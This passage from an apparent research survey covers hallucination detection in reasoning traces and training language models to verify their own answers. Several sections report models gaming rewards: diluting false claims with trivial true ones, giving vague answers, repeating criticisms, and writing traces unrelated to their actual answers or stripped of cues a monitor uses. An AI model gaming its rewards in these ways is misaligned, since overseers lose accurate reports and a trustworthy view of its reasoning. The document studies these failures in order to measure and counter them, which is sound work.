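Qiu and colleagues also gave five Qwen3 models two kinds of help with the text passages: thinking mode and web search results added to the prompt.

Thinking made the models better at finding and correcting errors in passages about real subjects. One passage said that Samsung's television service used the webOS operating system. While thinking, the model identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's, and it corrected the passage. Thinking also prevented some false alarms. Both effects depend on knowledge the model already has.

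Search results usually helped more. With them, models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and were uncertain less often. Weaker models gained the most, though some still did worse than the best models did without search. Search results can be incomplete or irrelevant, and a weak model may fail to use even good ones. The test was also well suited to search, because many passages were altered Wikipedia text and the originals were probably easy to find.

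On invented subjects, thinking made the models less likely to answer "uncertain" and more likely to call a passage hallucinated. This raised their scores because every passage in the test was false. Thinking cannot establish that a person does not exist, so the models had become more willing to give a definite verdict on the same evidence. That willingness was a disadvantage on Liu and colleagues' questions about software records, some of which had no answer that a model could determine.

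### The memo in the pipeline

The invented memo about a clinical trial made five claims. They become six when each is rewritten to stand alone, because the last one combines two claims, that a review exists and that it agrees with the memo.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 120 patients in the trial received the treatment. | The report gives 120. | Supported |
| 12 of the 120 treated patients relapsed. | The report gives 18. | Contradicted |
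| The relapse rate among treated patients was 10%. | 18 of 120 is 15%. | Contradicted |
| Treatment cut the relapse rate by 20% compared with no treatment. | 15% is half of the untreated rate of 30%, so the cut was 50%. | Contradicted |
| The named 2019 review exists. | The report doesn't mention it, and a search finds nothing. | Undecided |
| The review found that the treatment reduces relapses. | There is no text to compare. | Undecided |

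A checker can use the report to decide whether the first four claims are true. The splitter's rewriting matters for the second claim because the memo's phrase "12 of them relapsed" doesn't identify the group. If the splitter turned this into "12 patients relapsed", a checker might compare it with the 48 relapses across both groups. It would still reject the claim but propose the wrong correction.

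The judge needs to reason about the third and fourth claims, since neither 15% nor 50% appears in the report. MARCH instructs the Checker not to infer anything that the documents do not state. A Checker that took this literally would reply "Cannot answer" to both questions, and the mismatch would count against the memo, even if it were corrected to give 15% and 50%. For calculated figures, the judge must be able to do the arithmetic or pass it to a program, as FacTool does.

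Checking whether the review exists requires a search, preferably of an academic index. If the search finds nothing, thinking longer about whether the review sounds real gives the model no new evidence. The search might instead return a real 2019 review of the same treatment, but by other authors. A careless judge would accept it as support, so the judge has to compare the authors, title and journal as well as the conclusion.

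## Looking for errors in the reasoning trace

Checking the memo against the trial report shows that 12 should be 18, but not how the model arrived at 12. It may have read the wrong row of a table, or read 18 correctly and miscopied it several steps later. If the model wrote a reasoning trace first, a checker can look there for the mistake. This can work even without a source document, because some arithmetic and logic errors are visible in the steps.

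### What a trace adds to the answer

A trace can contain the same kinds of error as the memo: unsupported premises, invalid inferences and the reuse of earlier errors. An error that the model mentions and then abandons doesn't count as reuse. Yu and colleagues also look for cases where the steps in the trace support one answer but the model gives another.

One of their cases contains a contradiction. The model has to decide which of three statements are enough to identify a number. It correctly derives 43 from statement I together with either II or III. It then wrongly treats II and III as sufficient together, although both give only the difference between the digits. No later step uses this mistake. But the model also picks an answer option that conflicts with its own correct results, and redoing the faulty step would not fix that.

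The trace that gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 contains an invalid inference and a later step that reuses it. The correct remainder is 1, since 33 × 31 is 1,023, and a short program can confirm this. How much a checker can diagnose of these errors depends on whether the provider discloses the full trace, a summary or only the answer.

| What the checker sees | What it can establish | What stays unknown |
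|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The 29 is wrong, three other remainders are wrong, later products use them, and the answer agrees with the faulty work | Whether these steps determined the answer |
| Summary | Whether the steps it includes are correct | What happened in the steps it omits |
| Answer only | Whether the answer is right, if the checker can solve the problem or has a reference answer | Which step went wrong, and whether later steps reused the error |

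The mistake would be visible in a summary that includes the remainder 29, but not in one that only describes the model taking remainders and multiplying them.

Even with the full trace, annotators agree more on some kinds of error than others. The two annotators who labeled 48 traces for the survey agreed completely on whether the answer contradicted the trace, although they found only four such contradictions. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.86 for reuse of an error, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.65 for unsupported premises. Both annotators were given the same division into steps, so agreement would probably be lower if they had divided the traces themselves.

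### Comparing several traces

A detector can look for signs of error without judging each step. One approach is to have the model reason through a question several times and measure whether the traces agree. Semantic entropy compares only the answers, but conflicting traces can reach the same answer. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of four answers mentioned New York City, while the traces behind them made different and often inaccurate claims.

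Their detector, RACE, starts with one main response and five more samples. A small model, trained for this purpose, condenses each trace to the steps needed for its answer. RACE then adds up four scores, and a higher total means that the main answer is more likely to be a hallucination:

- Reasoning consistency measures how strongly the sampled traces contradict the steps of the main one.
- Answer uncertainty measures how spread out the sampled answers are, using a variant of semantic entropy.
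- Alignment measures how well the main trace predicts the sampled answers. A language model reads the trace, and RACE records how uncertain it is about each answer's words.
- Coherence is the share of names and other entities in the full main trace that the condensed version leaves out. A high share suggests that the model speculated a lot.

To compute the consistency score, a classifier estimates the probability that each sampled trace contradicts a given step of the main trace. If *c*<sub>j</sub> is the average of these probabilities for step *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the step's importance to the answer, then

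consistency score = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub> *c*<sub>j</sub>

Suppose a trace has two steps with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the average probability of contradiction is 0.6 for the more important step and 0.1 for the other, the score is 0.45.

The researchers tested RACE on six reasoning models and four sets of factual questions, 24 combinations in all. It had a higher AUROC (where 50% is chance) than every other method in 23 of them, by 0.7 to 6.3 points. On the HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, the consistency score was the best single signal, and for one model it did slightly better alone than all four signals together. The coherence score alone was only slightly better than chance, at 51% to 57%. Condensing the traces was essential, since adding a comparison of the raw traces to an answer-only detector usually made it worse.

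RACE took about 49% more time than generating a single response, mostly because of the extra samples. It also shares a limitation with other methods that compare samples. As Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, a problem can have many valid lines of reasoning, so two traces may differ without either being wrong.

### Reading the model's internal activity

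Other detectors use the computation that produces the text. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the model's internal state. Anyone who runs an open model can record these numbers, but users of most commercial models can't.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, use the late layers to estimate how much work the model did on each step. They convert the state at each late layer into a set of probabilities for the next token and compare it with the final layer's probabilities:

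reasoning score = average of D(*q*<sub>final</sub>, *q*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *q*<sub>j</sub> is the prediction at late layer *j*, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average covers the selected late layers and all the tokens in the step. The score is high when the late layers were still changing the prediction and low when it had settled before them, which Sun and colleagues interpret as shallow pattern matching.

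To test this interpretation, they added irrelevant remarks to grade-school math problems. Steps in which the remarks misled the model had significantly lower scores than other steps. But in steps with very high scores, the model had often "corrected" something that was already right.

The detector combines the average score with three warning signs: wide swings in the scores of early steps, later steps that draw heavily on earlier ones with unusually low or high scores, and scores that rise together with perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions, and it is normally lower in steps with higher scores.

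With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the detector's AUROC was 80% on mathematics, 74% on questions that combine several facts, and 65% on science. GPT-4o, which read the text of the same traces, scored 75%, 71% and 70%. Using internal activity therefore helped on two of the three subjects, but GPT-4o is a weak baseline by 2026 standards. Sun and colleagues' description of the score as a measure of "depth" is also an interpretation, since the late layers might change a prediction because two wordings are about equally likely.

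#### Updating the estimate as the trace grows

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk of hallucination after every sentence, so that a model that makes an early error can be stopped before it finishes the trace. They use two probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal state. The first estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error. The second uses that estimate and the internal state to estimate whether the reasoning so far rests on errors.

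In the remainder example, the sentence-level estimate should jump when the model writes 29. The running estimate should stay high while later products use that number, even if each multiplication is valid. It should fall if the model corrects the remainder to 1.

The researchers trained and tested the probes on more than 10,000 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sentence-level probe reached an AUROC of 87% to 93%. Its accuracy on the DeepSeek model was 92.7%, which is less impressive than it looks. Only 13.7% of that model's steps contained hallucinations, so a detector that labeled every step hallucination-free would have been right about 86% of the time.

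On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also missed most early errors. They found only 31% to 34% of the errors in the first third of a trace, but over 80% in the last third. About three-quarters of their warnings were correct throughout the trace. By the time the probes detect most errors, the model has already done much of the work that depends on the early ones. Overall, the method classified 78% of traces correctly as the model reasoned.

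Claude 4.5 produced the labels, and the researchers used the correctness of the final answer to guide the labeling. This may have led the model to judge steps in a failed trace more harshly than identical steps in a successful one.

#### Testing how stable the answer is

Answer-agreement shaping, from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, uses a single trace and disturbs the model just before it answers:

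1. The model writes its trace and answer as usual.
2. The researchers add a little random noise to the internal state at the last token of the trace, and the model answers again from there. They repeat this several times.
3. They label each new answer by whether it agrees with the original.
4. They train a small add-on that converts the internal state behind an answer into a new set of numbers. Answers that agree end up close together, and answers that disagree end up far apart.

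A detector then takes the converted numbers as input. The idea is that small disturbances change a hallucinated answer more easily than a well-supported one. The noise is needed only in training, so checking a new answer takes no extra samples. The add-on can be trained without labels showing which answers are true, though some of the detectors that use it need them.

The add-on raised the detection score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to 86.64%, an improvement of 19.79% over the unconverted state. Without the add-on, including the trace sometimes made detection worse, as raw traces did in the RACE experiments. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to variation in wording and style unrelated to whether the answer is right.

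Like semantic entropy, the method can miss errors that the model makes consistently, because small disturbances are unlikely to change them.

### Where an error shows and where it began

These detectors mostly produce a warning about a whole response, but repairing a trace requires knowing which step to fix. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the obvious procedure, checking the steps in order and stopping at the first one that doesn't follow from those before it, often finds the wrong step. In a medical case, for example, an early decision may sound reasonable but put the reasoning on a mistaken diagnostic path, and the first step that looks suspicious may come much later.

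The PRO method uses a language model without special training. It checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks again. It then shortlists up to five possible origins of the error, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. Finally, it picks the most likely origin by comparison.

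The table compares PRO with GoV, a method that checks each step only against what came before it. People labeled the first error in the mathematical traces, and the researchers made the faulty medical traces by inserting errors. "Located" is the share of faulty traces in which the method found the first wrong step. "False alarms" is the share of sound traces in which it reported an error, calculated from the published accuracy.

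| Checking model | Math, located (GoV → PRO) | Math, false alarms | Medical, located | Medical, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% → 68.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% | 27.6% → 40.0% | 18.2% → 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% → 76.8% | 2.6% → 9.3% | 28.9% → 38.2% | 19.6% → 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% → 80.7% | 4.7% → 4.7% | 33.8% → 42.2% | 40.9% → 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% → 70.5% | 6.7% → 7.2% | 12.4% → 27.1% | 11.6% → 13.3% |

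The gains were small on mathematics. On medical traces, PRO located many more errors, but it also raised more false alarms with every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it reported an error in about half of the traces that had none. A doctor reviewing flagged cases might accept that, but an automatic repair system would rewrite a lot of correct reasoning.

A test with controlled problem sizes supports the explanation that PRO helps when errors spread. The task was to add up numbers arranged in a triangle. With two rows, where an error has little room to spread, PRO scored 98.4% and GoV 99.4%. With eight rows, PRO scored 56.5% and GoV 46.6%. PRO's parts also depend on each other. On the mathematical traces, Qwen2.5-32B located 56.3% of first errors with none of PRO's three additions, but only 44.9% with all of them except the final comparison.

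Finding where a hallucination begins doesn't guarantee that it can be corrected. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning traces about internet standards, where claims can be checked against the standards documents. Editing the hallucinated reasoning changed the final outcome in only 22.5% of cases, and the models tended to return to the original mistake.

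Reflection often made things worse in these traces. When the model hallucinated on questions with accurate premises, it reconsidered an average of 9.3 times per trace, compared with 4.4 when it answered correctly. The researchers also wrote questions that contained false statements. The model sometimes recognized a false statement and then invented further facts that fit it. It resisted the false premises consistently enough to count as a success on only 92 of 863 questions.

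### Do these detectors judge the reasoning?

Two studies test whether detectors that look accurate on ordinary benchmarks still work when a model reasons at length, and whether the detectors' output depends on the reasoning at all.

#### Step-by-step answers weaken some cues

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on direct answers and on answers the model gave after being prompted to reason step by step. AUROC was lower with step-by-step prompting in 440 (57%) of the 768 combinations of detector, model, dataset, prompt and labeling method.

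In one example, a model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. After step-by-step prompting, its answer was still wrong, but it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling was more informative, because the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another, which at least showed that the model's answers were inconsistent.

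The overall figure depends a good deal on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. In the detailed counts they published for seven of the detectors, detection got worse in 66% of those combinations when they labeled answers by matching text, and in 53% when they labeled answers by meaning. *The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, gives reason to distrust text matching. It reports that ROUGE, a common score based on shared words, disagrees with human judgment, and that several established detectors score up to 45.9% lower under measures closer to human judgment.

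Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods comparing several samples degrade least and methods asking the model to evaluate itself degrade most. The counts only partly support this. One self-evaluation method got worse in 68 of 96 combinations, compared with 48 and 56 for two sampling methods, but a method based on the model's attention patterns got worse in only 41.

Step-by-step prompting can reduce the number of undetected errors even when it weakens detection, because the model makes fewer errors. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%, while the AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. If a detector consequently caught 50% of errors instead of 60%, undetected errors per 100 answers would still fall from 7.7 to 4.2. However, the remaining errors would be harder to spot, and more of them would come with a persuasive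 explanation.

#### Swapping or removing the answer

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, test whether a detector uses the reasoning or only the answer. They take ten traces per question and change only the ending. In the answer-swap test, they replace every final answer with the correct one, in the same format. In the answer-removal test, they delete the steps that state an answer. Each trace keeps its original label, so one that led to a wrong answer still counts as wrong. Because the body of the reasoning is unchanged, a detector that relies on it should still distinguish the traces labeled wrong from those labeled correct.

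The researchers ran eight detectors on five models and four sets of problems. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors on Gemma 3 27B. The number before each slash is from the answer-swap test, and the number after it is from the answer-removal test.

| Detector | Tracking swapped objects | Graduate-level science | Competition math | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of semantic entropy | 50.0 / 62.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 51.4 |
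| RACE | 76.2 / 54.7 | 24.3 / 59.0 | 36.9 / 70.0 | 60.6 / 64.2 |
| Contradictions between samples | 67.0 / 68.0 | 56.3 / 55.6 | 70.2 / 70.1 | 50.0 / 44.7 |
| TRACT | 77.0 / 77.0 | 73.9 / 73.9 | 79.7 / 79.6 | 63.0 / 63.0 |

As expected, the variant of semantic entropy scores exactly 50 after the swap, because it was designed only to compare answers and these are now all identical. The result for RACE matters more because RACE is meant to evaluate reasoning. Its score of 24.3 on the science questions means that it rated a faulty trace as safer than a sound one about three times out of four. The swap therefore changed RACE's verdicts a great deal, although the reasoning stayed the same.

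TRACT, which Zollicoffer and colleagues introduce in the same work, performed best after both changes. It uses no second model and only counts features of the text. It rates a trace as worse if the trace contains many self-directed questions, more hedging as it goes on, or steps of increasingly irregular length. It also rates a trace as worse if the samples use different words at the midpoint and the end. TRACT had the highest score in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set after the answer swap, and in 14 after removal.

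That stability is partly by design, because TRACT discards answer announcements before it computes anything. More importantly, its scores without them were usually well above chance. There were exceptions. For example, TRACT scored below chance (44.6%) with Amazon's Nova Pro on the object-tracking problems. Some simpler methods, including the one that looks for contradictions between samples, also worked on mathematics without the announcements, but they were often near chance elsewhere.

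Passing these tests does not show that a detector can recognize an invalid step. TRACT detects signs of unsettled reasoning, which a tidy, confident derivation with one wrong remainder may not contain. The labels also record only whether the original answer was correct, so a trace that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counts as sound. The tests cover only detectors that read text, so they don't show how well methods based on internal activity would perform.

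Using the answer is reasonable when the goal is only to catch wrong answers. On unmodified traces, combining TRACT with the best other detector raised its average AUROC by 5 to 20 points, depending on the model. The tests matter when the goal is to learn whether the reasoning is sound or where to repair it.

### When the trace is not how the model got its answer

This section treats the trace as a record of work that a checker can inspect. But a model may settle on an answer for one reason and write down another, and reading the trace more carefully can't rule this out. Yu and colleagues note that checking for this requires changing a premise or a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

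In the remainder example, we could replace 29 with 1 and let the model continue. If the final answer changed, the number mattered. If it didn't, the model might be ignoring its written steps, but the three other wrong remainders could be keeping the answer wrong, so a fair test would have to correct all four.

Some of the computation that affects a model's answer does not appear in its reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model gave the correct year in answer to a question about Mary Engle Pennington after a trace that contained almost no relevant facts, and again after meaningless filler of the same length. A checker would have found nothing to confirm or correct in either text.

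Developers can also change what a trace reveals. Yu and colleagues cite work in which training a model to write shorter traces removed cues that a monitor could use, with little loss of accuracy. Giving a checker a summary instead of the full trace has a similar effect, but it doesn't change the model's own reasoning.

How much this limits a checker depends on the task. If the premises are true and every step leading to the answer is valid, the answer is right, however the model arrived at it. Traces are therefore very useful in mathematics, where a program or a careful reader can verify a complete derivation. But a trace that ends with "I recall that the drug was approved in 2016" does not prove the date. A trace that lists several considerations and then picks a diagnosis does not prove the diagnosis either, because another one might fit the same list. In such cases a checker can still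 catch false statements and contradictions, but finding none is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

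## Training models to verify what they say

The checks described so far examine text that a model has already written. Training can change what the model writes and teach it to check an answer before giving it. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, so what the model learns depends on what earns the reward.

### How an answer earns credit

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. As when training detectors for hallucinated words, the model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

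Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and two are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. Training makes every token in the two right answers more likely and every token in the other six less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

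An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so false steps get credit when the final answer is right. Suppose a model is asked whether the treatment in the hospital analyst's trial report reduced relapses. If it misreads 18 relapses as 12 but still correctly answers "yes", training makes the misreading more likely, along with the rest of the trace. Over many samples, training will make false steps less likely if they usually lead to wrong answers, but those that rarely affect the answer can persist.

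An outcome reward also gives the model no reason to abstain, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn 1. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to science questions by invalid methods. It conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, but this still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

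There is better evidence that outcome rewards can leave the trace and the answer disconnected. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. To see whether the model used a trace, they cut it off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. To see whether the trace was clear, they removed the answer from it and had a second model predict the answer, once with the original question and once without. If the two predictions matched, they counted the trace as sufficient by itself.

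Training raised accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On 18 tasks, the trained model's traces hardly affected its answers. Where both measures were low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the model had probably learned the task without needing the trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A little supervised training on good traces beforehand helped. Adding the two measures to the reward also helped, and did not reduce accuracy. But neither measure tests whether the steps in a trace are true.

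### Rewards for individual steps

A step reward, often called a process reward, scores each intermediate step, so it can give a false step less credit than the correct steps around it. However, something has to judge the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the judge is usually another trained model, which can be biased or exploited, whereas a program can check a final answer against the answer key.

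Even accurate scores for single steps may not produce sound reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school mathematics. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for traces that ran much too long. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and inspected the traces for 45 of them.

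| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid traces | Average deviation from the reference number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct answers but the fewest valid traces. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports higher step validity for this version. The model wrote long traces whose individual calculations were often right but contradicted one another. Adding a small reward for the final answer largely fixed this, although 45 traces from one tiny model are weak evidence that the method works in general.

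Models can also exploit step rewards. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models padded their mathematics with correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote almost no steps, and became no more accurate. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many reward designs were tried on three sizes of model, with scores from a language model, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty, but none gave a useful learning signal. The designs that looked plausible suited only one kind of problem.

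In formal logic, a proof checker can replace the model that judges the steps. *VeriLogic* (2026) has a model argue separately that a statement is true, false or unknown. The "true" and "false" arguments are rewarded partly for including a proof that the checker accepts. The "unknown" argument earns no proof reward, because failing to prove or disprove a statement does not show that it is undecidable from the premises.

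*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a language model to verify proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier can itself hallucinate faults that a proof does not contain, so the developers added a second check of whether the reported faults are real. Training then rewards the model that writes the proofs for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

Models can also exploit rewards for criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to critique responses was rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made, and it began to produce far too many criticisms. When the reward also counted precision, the model eventually learned to repeat the same criticism.

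### Rewards for factual claims

A factuality reward compares claims with evidence, much as the claim-checking pipeline does, but uses the verdicts to train the model. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) introduces FSPO, a method that splits the reasoning trace into sentences and has a language model judge whether supplied evidence supports each one. The total reward combines these verdicts with the correctness of the answer. *KnowRL* (2025) likewise rewards factual accuracy in the thinking as well as the final answer.

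Checking claims one by one doesn't detect what the model leaves out or measure whether a true claim is useful. If the penalty is the share of claims that are false, a response with 4 false claims out of 20 can halve its penalty by adding 20 true but trivial ones. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, identifies this dilution as a weakness of simple hallucination penalties. Models can also avoid errors by giving very short or uninformative answers, which *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a common failure. When models in that paper were rewarded for making as many claims as the original model, they gave longer answers, but with a higher risk of hallucination.

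*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measured the trade-off more closely. When the reward covered only factual claims, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were irrelevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4%. This version's precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supported, was 23.1 points higher than before training, and its responses contained 23% more detail. A version with a heavier reward for detail made 88% more claims than the original at nearly the same precision, but the judge preferred it only 45.7% of the time.

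*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) argues for a binary, all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved documents. In its comparisons, a model trained on a graded score for individual claims began to write more vaguely, while the binary reward removed errors and kept the detail. A language model judging without documents was a poor substitute because it favored elaborate answers. For mathematics, *Euston* (2026) replaces the judge with a fixed rule that matches the final "True" or "False" with the answer key, so flattering text does not raise the reward. This works only when an answer key exists and a short answer is enough.

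### Teaching a model to check and abstain

VeriFY, from Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, uses no reinforcement learning. It shows a model worked examples of checking an answer, built from the model's own replies to trivia questions:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a verification question that approaches the same fact differently, for example by rephrasing it or shifting the time frame.
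3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its original answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the verification question and reply in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, it ends with an abstention.

The researchers kept an example only if the second answer matched a correct first answer or differed from a wrong one. They used the answer key to determine which answers were right, so a model could not approve its own mistakes.

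Ordinary training on such examples would teach the model to reproduce every token in them, including the false answers. Suppose the first answer to the question about Mary Engle Pennington is 2019, but the right year is 2018. VeriFY leaves "2019" in the text that the model reads but excludes it from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This trains the model to check the answer and declare a conflict, but not to produce the false date. Minimal masking excludes only the false stages, while span masking excludes everything up to the last false one.

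The evaluation uses precision and recall, but this recall is not the share of hallucinations that a checker flags:

- Precision = correct answers ÷ all answers given
- Recall = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + unnecessary abstentions)

An abstention counts as unnecessary if the model answered that question correctly before the training. Recall therefore measures how much of the model's earlier knowledge still appears in its answers. An untrained model that answers everything has no unnecessary abstentions, and abstaining on a question the model didn't answer correctly before training doesn't count against it.

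The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA. Knowledge probing trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains if they disagree.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Unnecessary abstentions | Other abstentions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% | 77.8% | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 82.8% |
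| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% | 88.4% | 93.9% |

VeriFY with minimal masking cut wrong answers by more than half, mainly by answering fewer questions. Coverage fell from 99% to 84%, and selective risk from 22% to about 12%. The share of questions answered correctly fell by 2.7 points, less than the 4.8 points lost to unnecessary abstentions, so the model must have answered some questions correctly that it had missed before. Self-consistency did nearly as well on this model, but it needs several samples for every question, and on Qwen2.5-3B it answered only 14.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.0% for VeriFY.

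Masking preserved correct answers in all eight models tested, but in five of them, the version without masking gave fewer wrong answers than the one with minimal masking. This does not quite match the rationale for masking.

The benefit carried over only partly to other questions. After Gemma-2-9B was trained on TriviaQA alone, its precision rose from 44.2% to 56.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and from 50.0% to 58.2% on FreshQA, which includes recent facts. On HotpotQA, 44% of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

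Training a model on examples from another model family also failed to teach it when to abstain. Gemma-2-9B abstained on 1.5% of questions after training on Qwen2.5-7B's examples, and its precision barely improved. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that signs of uncertainty inside a model are specific to its family.

VeriFY's filter also removes examples in which the model gives the same wrong answer twice, so the remaining examples never show how to catch a consistent error. Like semantic entropy, VeriFY probably works best on answers that were already unstable.

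### Teaching a model to judge its own solutions

Models that learn to solve problems do not necessarily get better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that learn to check solutions get better at solving problems. They used GRPO to train two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right.

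In the second version, the model first generates solutions, and a program checks their answers against the answer key. The model then reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's. The researchers drop problems that the model never solves, and they balance each batch so that half of the solutions are right. Otherwise, the model could earn most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict.

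Solving accuracy below is an average over six mathematics tests. Judging accuracy is measured on solutions written by a different model, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model size | Training | Solving accuracy | Average tokens per solution | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
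| | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The models trained only in judging solved about as many problems as those trained in solving, with much shorter traces. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to more selective checking. To test this, they inserted mistakes into partial solutions and had the models continue them. The models trained in judging recovered more often.

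The advantage in judging is smaller for larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model judged 64.5% of solutions correctly before training. Training it to solve problems raised that score by 4.4 points, and training it to judge solutions raised it by 5.0, so learning to solve does seem to teach some verification at that size. There were also losses that can't be seen in the averages. On the 2025 AIME, a hard math competition, the version trained to judge scored 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the version trained to solve.

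Practice in judging answers matched ordinary practice in solving problems, but neither improved the smallest model much. Its majority-vote score on the MATH500 test was 52.2% before any training, 54.2% after practice in solving and 55.2% after practice in judging. Alternating between the two kinds of practice gave more consistent gains over solving alone, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes.

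These gains in accuracy did not come from answering fewer questions, and the reward came from an answer key that does not share the model's errors. But all the tests were in mathematics, so the gains may not extend to factual recall, where checking helps less.

### Scoring steps with the model's own signals

Two methods give credit to individual steps without an outside judge of those steps. Both still use an answer key for the final answer.

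Sun and colleagues detect hallucinations with a reasoning score, which measures how much a model's late layers change their prediction during a reasoning step. They attribute shallow steps to training that rewards final answers, and the training method GRPO-R adds a bonus for steps with higher scores. Very high scores often accompany misguided corrections, so GRPO-R treats any score above a set threshold as zero.

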